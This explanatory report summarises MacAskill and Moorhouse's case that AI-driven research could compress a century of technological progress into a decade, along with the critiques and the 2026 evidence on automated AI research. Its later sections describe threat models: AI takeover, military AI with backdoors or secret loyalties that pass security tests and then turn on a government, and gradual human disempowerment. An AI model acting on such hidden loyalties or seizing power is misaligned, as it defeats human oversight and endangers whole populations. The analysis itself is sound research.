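# MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion": compressed decision-making and who gets to decide

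## The argument of March 2025 that institutions could not keep up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a research report by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, published on 11 March 2025 by Forethought, a small nonprofit in Oxford. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that people and institutions would then have to make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they can think them through. They expect this to follow from an intelligence explosion, a very rapid and sustained rise in the combined capabilities of AI systems, driven largely by AI doing AI research. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and could quite possibly start within ten years.

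### The authors and the view they oppose

MacAskill is a founding figure of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He wrote *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe the Future*. Moorhouse studied philosophy at Cambridge and, according to Forethought's profile *Fin Moorhouse*, has worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill started Forethought in mid-2024 with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Their launch announcement, *Forethought: a new AI macrostrategy group*, said the group aimed to work out how to navigate a possibly rapid transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Private donors fund Forethought, which had 15 staff in summer 2026, according to its *Operations Associate / Manager* job advertisement.

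MacAskill was once sceptical of the idea that the present is an unusually important moment in history. In a March 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled having argued some years earlier that technological progress had been steady for a century and that anyone who believes they live at the turning point is probably wrong. Since then he had informally compared the record of that style of reasoning, which extends broad trends, with the record of reasoning about underlying mechanisms. He judged that people who reasoned about mechanisms had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He admitted that he wished he had kept score more formally, and that superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) do not share many of his present views.

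MacAskill's second reason came from seminars he sat in on in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found them "pie-in-the-sky" but later watched the ideas shape the whole debate about AI that escapes human control, and he hoped early work on other problems could have the same effect. He uses "AGI preparedness" to mean the search for other neglected challenges about as important as the loss of control to AI. He and Moorhouse define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

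MacAskill and Moorhouse oppose a view they describe as common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. On this view, everything depends on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. If alignment fails, the result is AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. If alignment succeeds, people can ask the superintelligence to solve everything else. People who hold this view therefore see little point in working on anything but alignment now.

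The second half of that hope resembles a well-known pitch from the AI industry. According to McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis recalls pitching his company DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to first "solve intelligence", then "use it to solve everything else". This was a business plan unrelated to alignment, but it has the same second step. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two essays in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* as evidence that people hold the full all-or-nothing view, but one of the two fits badly. Barnes (2021), in *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, listed ways in which AI could make the world worse without extinction. One was that AI might let a single ruthless person's wishes prevail, whereas society now follows the blended and fairly moderate wishes of many people. This concern is much closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's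 own position than to the one they attack, so the citations leave open how many people hold the all-or-nothing view in its pure form.

Neither author belittles alignment. They call the risk of takeover more neglected than it should be. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, which he considers optimistic by the standards of people who worry about it. A low figure does raise the relative importance of his other problems, since the world is then more likely to survive long enough to face them. But he added that some people who put the figure at 70 per cent also support the agenda. His quarrel is with deferral as a general policy, that is, with leaving every problem for aligned superintelligence to solve later. (He and Moorhouse call this "punting", and accept it for some problems.)

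### A hundred years in ten

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much research as all AI systems combined. At human parity, this equals the effort of all human researchers. They calculate that AI research effort would keep growing after parity, far faster than the human research workforce ever has, and would probably produce a "century in a decade", meaning that ten years would bring a hundred years of technological progress at the past century's pace. Progress would be even faster with a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI improves it further without more computing hardware, but their conclusion does not depend on the loop.

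To illustrate that speed, they imagine that everything people discovered, invented and thought between 1925 and 2025 had come in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, from its outbreak to the atom bomb. Thirty former colonies become independent states, with written constitutions, within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union appear within eight months.

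Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. In the compressed timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. After that, the world goes through more than one nuclear close call a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, instead of more than three hours. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to persuade him.

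MacAskill and Moorhouse support this with testimony from Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. He later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's guess about what would have happened, but it is still direct evidence on the effect of having less time, and his twenty-four hours are close to the 31 hours of the imagined crisis.

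In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill worried that people would treat a century of progress in a decade as an upper bound. He called it a "lowball" and thought several centuries' worth in a decade quite possible. He illustrated that case with a medieval king who has to go from bows and arrows to atomic weapons against a country he had never heard of, a couple of months after learning that his god does not exist.

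### Why uneven speed matters

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that the story so far proves nothing. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including Kennedy's thinking, the same events would follow in the same order and everyone would make the same decisions. Their argument is that the processes would not all speed up together. AI can multiply research, but it does little toUDGE how fast people learn, talk things over or change their minds, and many institutions run on fixed calendars. If only technology speeds up, people and institutions become slower relative to everything they have to deal with.

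They therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment. Technology changes between 1925 and 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have less time to understand each new development and would be under more pressure to act on it, and serious blunders would be more likely.

The waking-hours version is better to reason with because it captures the ratio between how much there is to think about and how much thinking people can do. The 31-hour version comes from dividing every duration by ten, but a real crisis might not shrink that way, since its length depends on ships, messages and nerves as well as on technology.

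The following example is this report's, not the paper's. If technology advanced at ten times the past century's pace and constitutions stayed as they are, a president's four-year term would span forty years of technical change at the old pace. A president who took office with the technology of 1925 would leave with that of 1965, after the hydrogen bomb and the first people in orbit. A bill that takes two years from draft to final vote would span twenty years of change, so legislators with the technology of 2025 would be voting on a text written for the technology of 2005, two years before the first iPhone.

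Those calculations count inventions, but governments mostly have to deal with inventions in use. MacAskill conceded to 80,000 Hours that new ideas would spread more slowly than AI could produce them, which might greatly reduce the effect. The same delay should apply to any technology that millions of people must first adopt, but it would apply much less to a weapon, or to anything that one army or company can deploy by itself.

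Science would speed up unevenly too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. MacAskill remarked that an ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy would take 70 years, however clever the researchers were.

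### Would decisions get worse?

Faster technological change is less certain to lead to worse decisions than the thought experiment makes it seem. AI that can do the work of millions of scientists could presumably also advise government ministers. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with much of this. They expect AI to improve human reasoning on balance, and they look forward to AI forecasters, policy advisers that anticipate the effects of a law, and AI diplomats that find bargains human negotiators would miss.

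MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even with AI advice, good decisions would still have to wait for people to think and institutions to act. Somebody would have to read the advice, weigh it and be persuaded, and the pace and complexity of events could make it harder to choose between conflicting AI advisers, even when most of what they say is sound. The advice may also arrive late where it is needed most. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that firms might move quickly from human to AI management while governments held back over data privacy and procurement. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked whether handing political power to AI models would be legitimate at all.

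This answer works only as long as people insist on making the decisions themselves. A government that let AI systems decide for it would escape the limit of human speed, but it would no longer be governing. So the bottleneck is partly a choice, and the further people fell behind, the more they would lose by keeping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more tentative about treaties. They write that superintelligence would not "necessarily" do much to shorten the years that negotiations can take, which is in slight tension with their hopes for AI diplomats.

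Institutions have also moved quickly in emergencies, and a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses one such case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because a rule requires the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a schedule that stayed rigid when speed mattered most, and at ten times the pace that month would hold ten months of technical change. One could also read the case as a sign that institutions can speed up, since a month is not long for a drug regulator and the notice rule can be rewritten.

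The vaccine case does not show whether institutions could sustain such a pace. An emergency effort usually works by setting aside most other business to deal with one problem, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe many problems at once, for years. Wiblin asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this was possible but nowhere near enough, and he agreed that even getting consent to the change would take too long. Arithmetic supports him, since a chamber that now sits forty hours a week would get only about four times as many hours by never adjourning, and no member could follow more than a fraction of the debate.

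MacAskill's best evidence on this point is the history of nuclear warheads, which he mentioned almost in passing. The number in the world rose steeply from zero, peaked in the 1980s and then gradually fell. He attributes the fall to human reasoning and to rivals talking to each other, which he calls "good — but slow". Societies learn a great deal by trial and error over a lifetime, but such learning is of little use when the whole upheaval lasts ten years. This is another historical analogy, however. The inference is plausible, but nobody in this discussion has measured how fast the quality of political decisions falls as the time for them shrinks.

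MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such rapid progress brings difficulties of its own, for which people could prepare. They say explicitly that they are not claiming it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. People could make worse decisions and still end up better off, because the same decade might bring cures, longer lives and great wealth. The last century was full of catastrophe, yet it left the world richer and freer. Speaking for himself, MacAskill went further, telling 80,000 Hours that he expects the pace to be too fast and would like to slow it, and that economic growth of around 10 per cent a year seems about right to him.

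### The grand challenges

The decisions at stake concern what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, developments whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes and is hard to reverse. The threshold is lower than for an existential risk, since MacAskill would count a development that changed the expected value of the future by as little as 0.1 per cent. Their list begins with AI takeover and new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones. It includes concentration of power, in which one country, company, small group or person gains control over a state, an economy or the world, and technologies that could fix one set of values in place indefinitely. It also covers the legal and moral standing of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, and AI's effects on what people believe. The final entries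 are abundance, which societies could fail to reach or share, and challenges nobody has thought of yet.

Many of these problems have little to do with how developers build or train AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines or spinning jennies.

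## The calculation behind a century in a decade, and the dispute over it

The grand challenges would come too fast for institutions to handle only if technology sped up about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for that speed-up on a calculation, much of it in the footnotes of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate how fast AI research effort is growing, assume that it keeps growing after it matches human research effort, and feed the result into an economic model of how research becomes technology.

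### A research workforce that grows 25-fold a year

Two trends make up the growth rate. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents. The computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If companies use both gains to run more copies of an AI researcher, the number of copies grows 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent.

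MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than the human workforce. They get this figure by dividing AI's growth rate of 2,400 per cent by the workforce's 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, since AI effort would double about every two and a half months and the human workforce about every eighteen years.

A critic who works in cognitive science objected in 2025 that the comparison is unfair because it includes every gain in AI hardware and efficiency but only the number of human researchers, who also get better computers and tools each year. This is a fair complaint about the ratio, but it weakens the conclusion only slightly, since the later steps depend on how fast AI effort itself grows. The critic also made the more serious point that the growth factors are not independent. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably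 fund fewer chips, and both trends would slow together.

One of the two authors replied that the trends must break down eventually, but that the computing power used to train models had already grown about a hundred million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He argued that someone who knew only that history should not assume the trends will end soon.

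MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because companies could use the gains to build cleverer AI researchers instead of more of them. But a calculation in one of their footnotes suggests it may be too high. In the main text they assume that doubling effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) halves the cost of running a model. In the footnote they calculate that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase for language models. Running costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold. The fall in prices supports the 25-fold figure, though prices can fall for reasons other than efficiency.

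MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two scenarios for the decade after AI reaches human parity, and both allow for some slowing. In the conservative scenario, training runs have already hit the limits of the power supply and there is no software feedback loop.

| Growth per year after human parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
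| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort, total over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

### From research effort to technology

To turn research effort into technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use what economists call an idea production function:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology. A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. S is the number of researchers, including the human equivalent of all AI research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

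MacAskill and Moorhouse set the exponent λ at 0.75 to account for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a hundred times as many people get only about thirty times as much done in a year. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for people making the easy discoveries first. With these values, once technology has reached twice its present level, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Both values come from a study of the period from 1930 to 2015 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold over roughly that time, while technology progressed at much the same pace.

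When the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology in this model settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent. A century of progress in a decade means growing at ten times that rate, 12.5 per cent, for ten years. To reach that rate at once, the world would need 21.5 times as many researchers, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is about ten. To sustain it, the number of researchers would also have to grow ten times faster than before, at 40 per cent a year, because discoveries would get harder ten times faster. Ten years of 40 per cent growth multiplies the workforce by about 29, so the total increase is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620-fold. If research effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about every year, an increase of about a thousandfold over the decade.

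Even the conservative scenario yields far more than a century of progress in a decade. With research effort growing fivefold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a lower result, 33 to 41 times the starting level, but that still equals about 280 to 300 years. The range depends on whether the initial research effort comes from the human workforce alone (the lower figure) or also includes an equal amount of AI effort (the higher figure).

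The crowding exponent may be too pessimistic for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent crowding occurs because the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands. Adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability in this way.

### Experiments, equipment and Trammell's objection

So far the model leaves out the laboratories, equipment and time for experiments that researchers also need, none of which grows 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore split research effort into a cognitive part, with an exponent of 0.7, and a physical part, with an exponent of 0.3. They take the 0.7 from the share of US research spending that goes to labour. If the physical part did not grow at all, cognitive effort would have to rise by a factor of 620 to the power of 1/0.7, which is just under 10,000.

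MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their required increase from a thousandfold to ten thousandfold to allow for physical limits. Their table shows a ten million-fold increase in the conservative scenario. When they close the argument, they put the lower end at ten billion-fold, a thousand times higher, and do not explain the discrepancy. Both figures are far above the requirement.

The result depends heavily on the form of the equation. Under the 0.7 rule, enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. But the rule comes from laboratories where people and equipment have grown more or less together, and nobody has seen what happens when thinking grows ten thousandfold and equipment stays the same.

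The economist Phil Trammell suggested to MacAskill and Moorhouse a model in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do. They first take on the work that many people can do in parallel, until almost all that remains is waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Technological growth then rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each tenfold increase adds about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase would bring growth to 19.6 per cent a year, compared with a target of 15 per cent, which is ten times the baseline in this version. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the result is close enough to the target that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of making discoveries.

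Their comparison is still too favourable, because growth reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade, when research effort has finished rising. If research effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, which gives about 70 years of progress. A full century would require research effort to grow about 26 billion-fold, which happens in the aggressive scenario but not in the conservative one. So if Trammell's model is right, the conclusion does not hold on conservative assumptions. It would need continued growth in training hardware, a software feedback loop, or both.

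MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for thinking that physical limits will not be so restrictive. With so much thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to designing the best possible experiments. AI systems could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They could also master many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. These reasons seem plausible, but we can't tell from them which equation is closer to the truth.

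MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average. Even with no progress in medicine, there could be a century's worth of progress overall if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. This supports their calculation but somewhat weakens their wider argument, because the hardest decisions in their compressed twentieth century came from physical technology, above all the atomic bomb. A century of progress made up largely of theorems would put much less strain on governments.

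### The software feedback loop

Most inventions help researchers a little without setting off a feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, which came out in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including those designing the next copier at Xerox, but the effect on later copiers died out almost at once. For AI software to keep speeding up its own improvement, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row.

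"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. It cites estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho that the condition for such a loop is usually met in several areas of software. A 2025 critic found this evidence unconvincing because it covers computer vision, one measure of learning efficiency, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, all much narrower than AI research as a whole. The data also span only ten years for computer vision and four for learning efficiency.

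*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) made the fuller case for the feedback loop two weeks after MacAskill and Moorhouse's report. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of people improving it grows, and found that the software is probably improving faster. Once AI does the research, better software means more and better researchers, so in their model progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips.

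Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They answer that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs before and could do so again. But those improvements came while computing power was growing quickly, and it is hard to know how many of them researchers would have found without that growth.

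Even researchers at Forethought still disagree about this. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discussed breakthroughs, such as the transformer, that help only at large scale. Automated researchers who can run only small experiments might never discover the next such breakthrough, however many of them there are. Davidson thinks a shortage of training data, at least, would not stop the loop. AI companies hold the data that would settle most of these questions.

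### Benchmarks and slow adoption

The calculation starts from the point when AI reaches human parity. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and could well come much sooner. They cited AI scores on doctoral-level science questions, programming problems and short machine-learning tasks. They also cited the length of task AI could complete, which was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, month-long tasks would be within reach in three to six years.

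The critic replied that such tests are weak evidence of research ability. Nobody had shown that models with high scores on multiple-choice science questions also do well at open-ended work, and some models had probably seen the test questions during training. He also thought AI was being adopted slowly. A large Danish survey of workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI had found effects of less than 1 per cent on pay and hours, and he knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated scientific research.

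The author who replied conceded a good deal. He agreed that benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to real work. In his example, AI speeds up a thousandfold the tasks that fill a fifth of a researcher's time, but the research as a whole goes only 25 per cent faster because the other tasks take as long as before. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at perhaps 40 per cent, and thought it unlikely that technology would be advancing at ten times the normal rate by 2030. He called even the main claim, that AI could greatly speed up technology after parity, plausible but not overwhelmingly likely.

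*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more confident in tone, calling a century in a decade "more likely than not" even after allowing for experiments and equipment. The two statements are consistent, because the decade begins at parity, not in 2025. Still, someone who read only the report would probably come away more confident than its author sounded under questioning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products from them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow, as it was with electricity, which took decades to benefit factories much because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform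 the economy too, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand caution.

If they are right, legislators would have much more time to respond than the compressed century suggests, though the delay would be shorter at an AI company that uses its own models for research.

### Evidence from late 2026

AI companies have quickly adopted AI for their own research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites this figure. The figure comes from a set of indicators that Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let the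 public track how much AI development is done by AI. OpenAI said that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

If AI took over 26 per cent of the work and did nothing for the rest, the staff could get through about 35 per cent more. The best evidence on the actual gain in speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

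The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the central estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

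AI's share of the credit is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Once he counts that extra computing power separately, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. His model has the same form as MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for physical limits, but with an exponent of 0.55 on research labour instead of 0.7. If 0.55 held for research in general, a century in a decade would take about 120,000 times as much cognitive effort, not 10,000. That is still well below ten million, but the margin disappears if AI running costs also fall as slowly as the footnote on language models implies.

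Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic has already passed the threshold its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, and that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The dispute over the feedback loop is about whether it compounds, and one doubling at one company cannot settle that. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to forecast where automated AI research is heading, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

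The 2025 complaint about benchmarks is much weaker now. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a test of whether AI can reproduce published research results. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. That test is itself a benchmark, but in 2026 AI also proved major results outside benchmarks. These were in mathematics and theoretical computer science, two of the fields in which MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected the greatest acceleration.

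The wider economy has shown no comparable jump. For decades US output per hour has grown by roughly 1 to 3 per cent a year. That is far below the 12.5 per cent a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of a century in a decade, though the model uses a slightly different measure. The slow growth fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow adoption, but it does not refute the forecast, which concerns the years after human parity.

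Forecasters who follow the debate closely remain divided. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent.

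Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the software feedback loop. Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of research returns that MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on, does not think the evidence is strong enough to give the loop a high probability. His median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. They agreed that even the lower probability is high enough that the world needs a plan.

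## Who would decide, and which decisions cannot wait for better AI

Any plan for an intelligence explosion depends on who can carry it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the speed of change could itself leave very few people with most of the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes four ways this might happen but does not put a probability on it.

### Four routes to concentrated power

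Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire and officials to administer the state, and both can abandon a leader who loses their support. If obedient AI systems did this work, he could do without those supporters. Drones and robots would put down an uprising that human soldiers might refuse to fire on. Alignment would not prevent this, because the danger comes from machines that do exactly what their owner wants. The regime might also outlast him, since people can copy AI systems with their loyalties unchanged.

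Replacing a human army would normally take decades, which would give legislators and officers time to object. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI and robots can do almost all skilled work, factories could build more factories, and industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. A government could then automate its forces within a single term of office.

Automated forces would also make coups easier. Plotters could seize control of a military's AI systems through political manoeuvres, a hidden backdoor, an insider's planted instructions or a cyberattack. The plotters could be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the systems, or leaders who want to stay in office. A company at the technological frontier could even build its own army.

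A coup has usually needed many willing people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, 2025), describes three ways in which AI could remove that need. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build in secret loyalties, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking until they are strong enough to seize power. Rapid progress makes exclusive access more dangerous, because a lead of a few months then means a much larger lead in ability.

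Economic power could concentrate without a coup. If AI does most of the work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, which are already distributed much more unequally than income. People without property could no longer catch up by working hard.

Differences in growth could also widen the gaps between countries' economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says in a footnote that if the US economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3 per cent, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. Growth of 1.5 per cent would in fact have left it nearly twice the size of Germany's, though still only a little over a third of its actual size in 2020.

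Under steady exponential growth, a country that is a year ahead of its rival stays the same multiple of the rival's size, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, that multiple rises too. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). A leader one period ahead has an economy of size e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times the follower's. That ratio is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2.

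The example leaves out trade, imitation and theft, all of which help followers. It also assumes that growth never levels off. If growth did level off, the follower would reach the same level one period after the leader, so a temporary lead matters most if the leader uses it while it lasts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a leader in AI might turn a temporary lead into lasting power. It could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulation in its own favor. Their historical example is Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times as large by 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia remains powerful today largely because of that land.

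All four routes are easier for people whose AI is better than everyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it an "open question" who would have access to superintelligent advice. It might be only the leaders of AI companies, or influential people in one country, or anyone who can download an open model. They write that if only a small group had access, the rest of society might struggle to hold that group to account.

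### Losing influence without a power grab

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival worry, that humans in general could lose influence without a coup, a plot or any sudden jump in AI ability. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because thousands of others earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money through useful work of her own. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

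If AI takes over the work, most people lose their wages and most of their power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that do not, and the winners use their wealth to lobby for rules that favour more automation. In the milder outcome, people stay rich while the economy increasingly serves ends that no human chose. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

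Both worries start from the fact that rulers and employers have always needed ordinary people. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's four routes, a few humans gain the power that others lose, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* much of it may pass to AI systems, and even company bosses may keep little. So dividing control of AI among many companies and countries is a good defence against a would-be dictator, but it does nothing to relieve the competition that pushes each of them to hand decisions to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this handover to AI among their competitive pressures, though they leave open whether the people affected would be worse off.

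Gradual disempowerment does not require a century of progress in a decade, so it remains a worry even if that forecast is wrong. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose power. Voters who were losing their livelihoods might well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult, because economic power also brings influence over politics and culture, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

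### Why some problems cannot wait

People who favour deferral would answer that aligned superintelligence could solve these problems later. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems. They see little point in searching without AI for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and they expect nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait.

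MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preventing power grabs cannot wait for better AI, mainly because a group could seize power before superintelligence arrives. AI of only intermediate ability might be enough for a group to entrench itself in control of a country or an AI company. That group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would come before AI takeover, since it is "surely easier" for AI systems to seize power when helping humans who already have a good deal of it.

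That seems right, though the danger of a human coup is hard to separate from the danger of misaligned AI. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with the weapons and cannot easily use other people to check on it. If the AI were misaligned, the coup would have given it an opportunity to take power itself.

Other problems may arise late but be solvable only early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large drone armies become. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing them can take months or longer, so the people in office when the intelligence explosion begins would probably make many of the decisions. If they had not learned the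 background by then, they might not have time to learn it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives less attention to a drawback of acting early. People who set precedents now know less than their successors will, and a bad treaty can last for 60 years as easily as a good one. One of the paper's suggestions is a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System. This would avoid most of the problem by leaving the real decision until superintelligence could help with it. The agreement also defers a decision, but it works only if governments accept it in advance.

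### A bargain for people who do not know who will win

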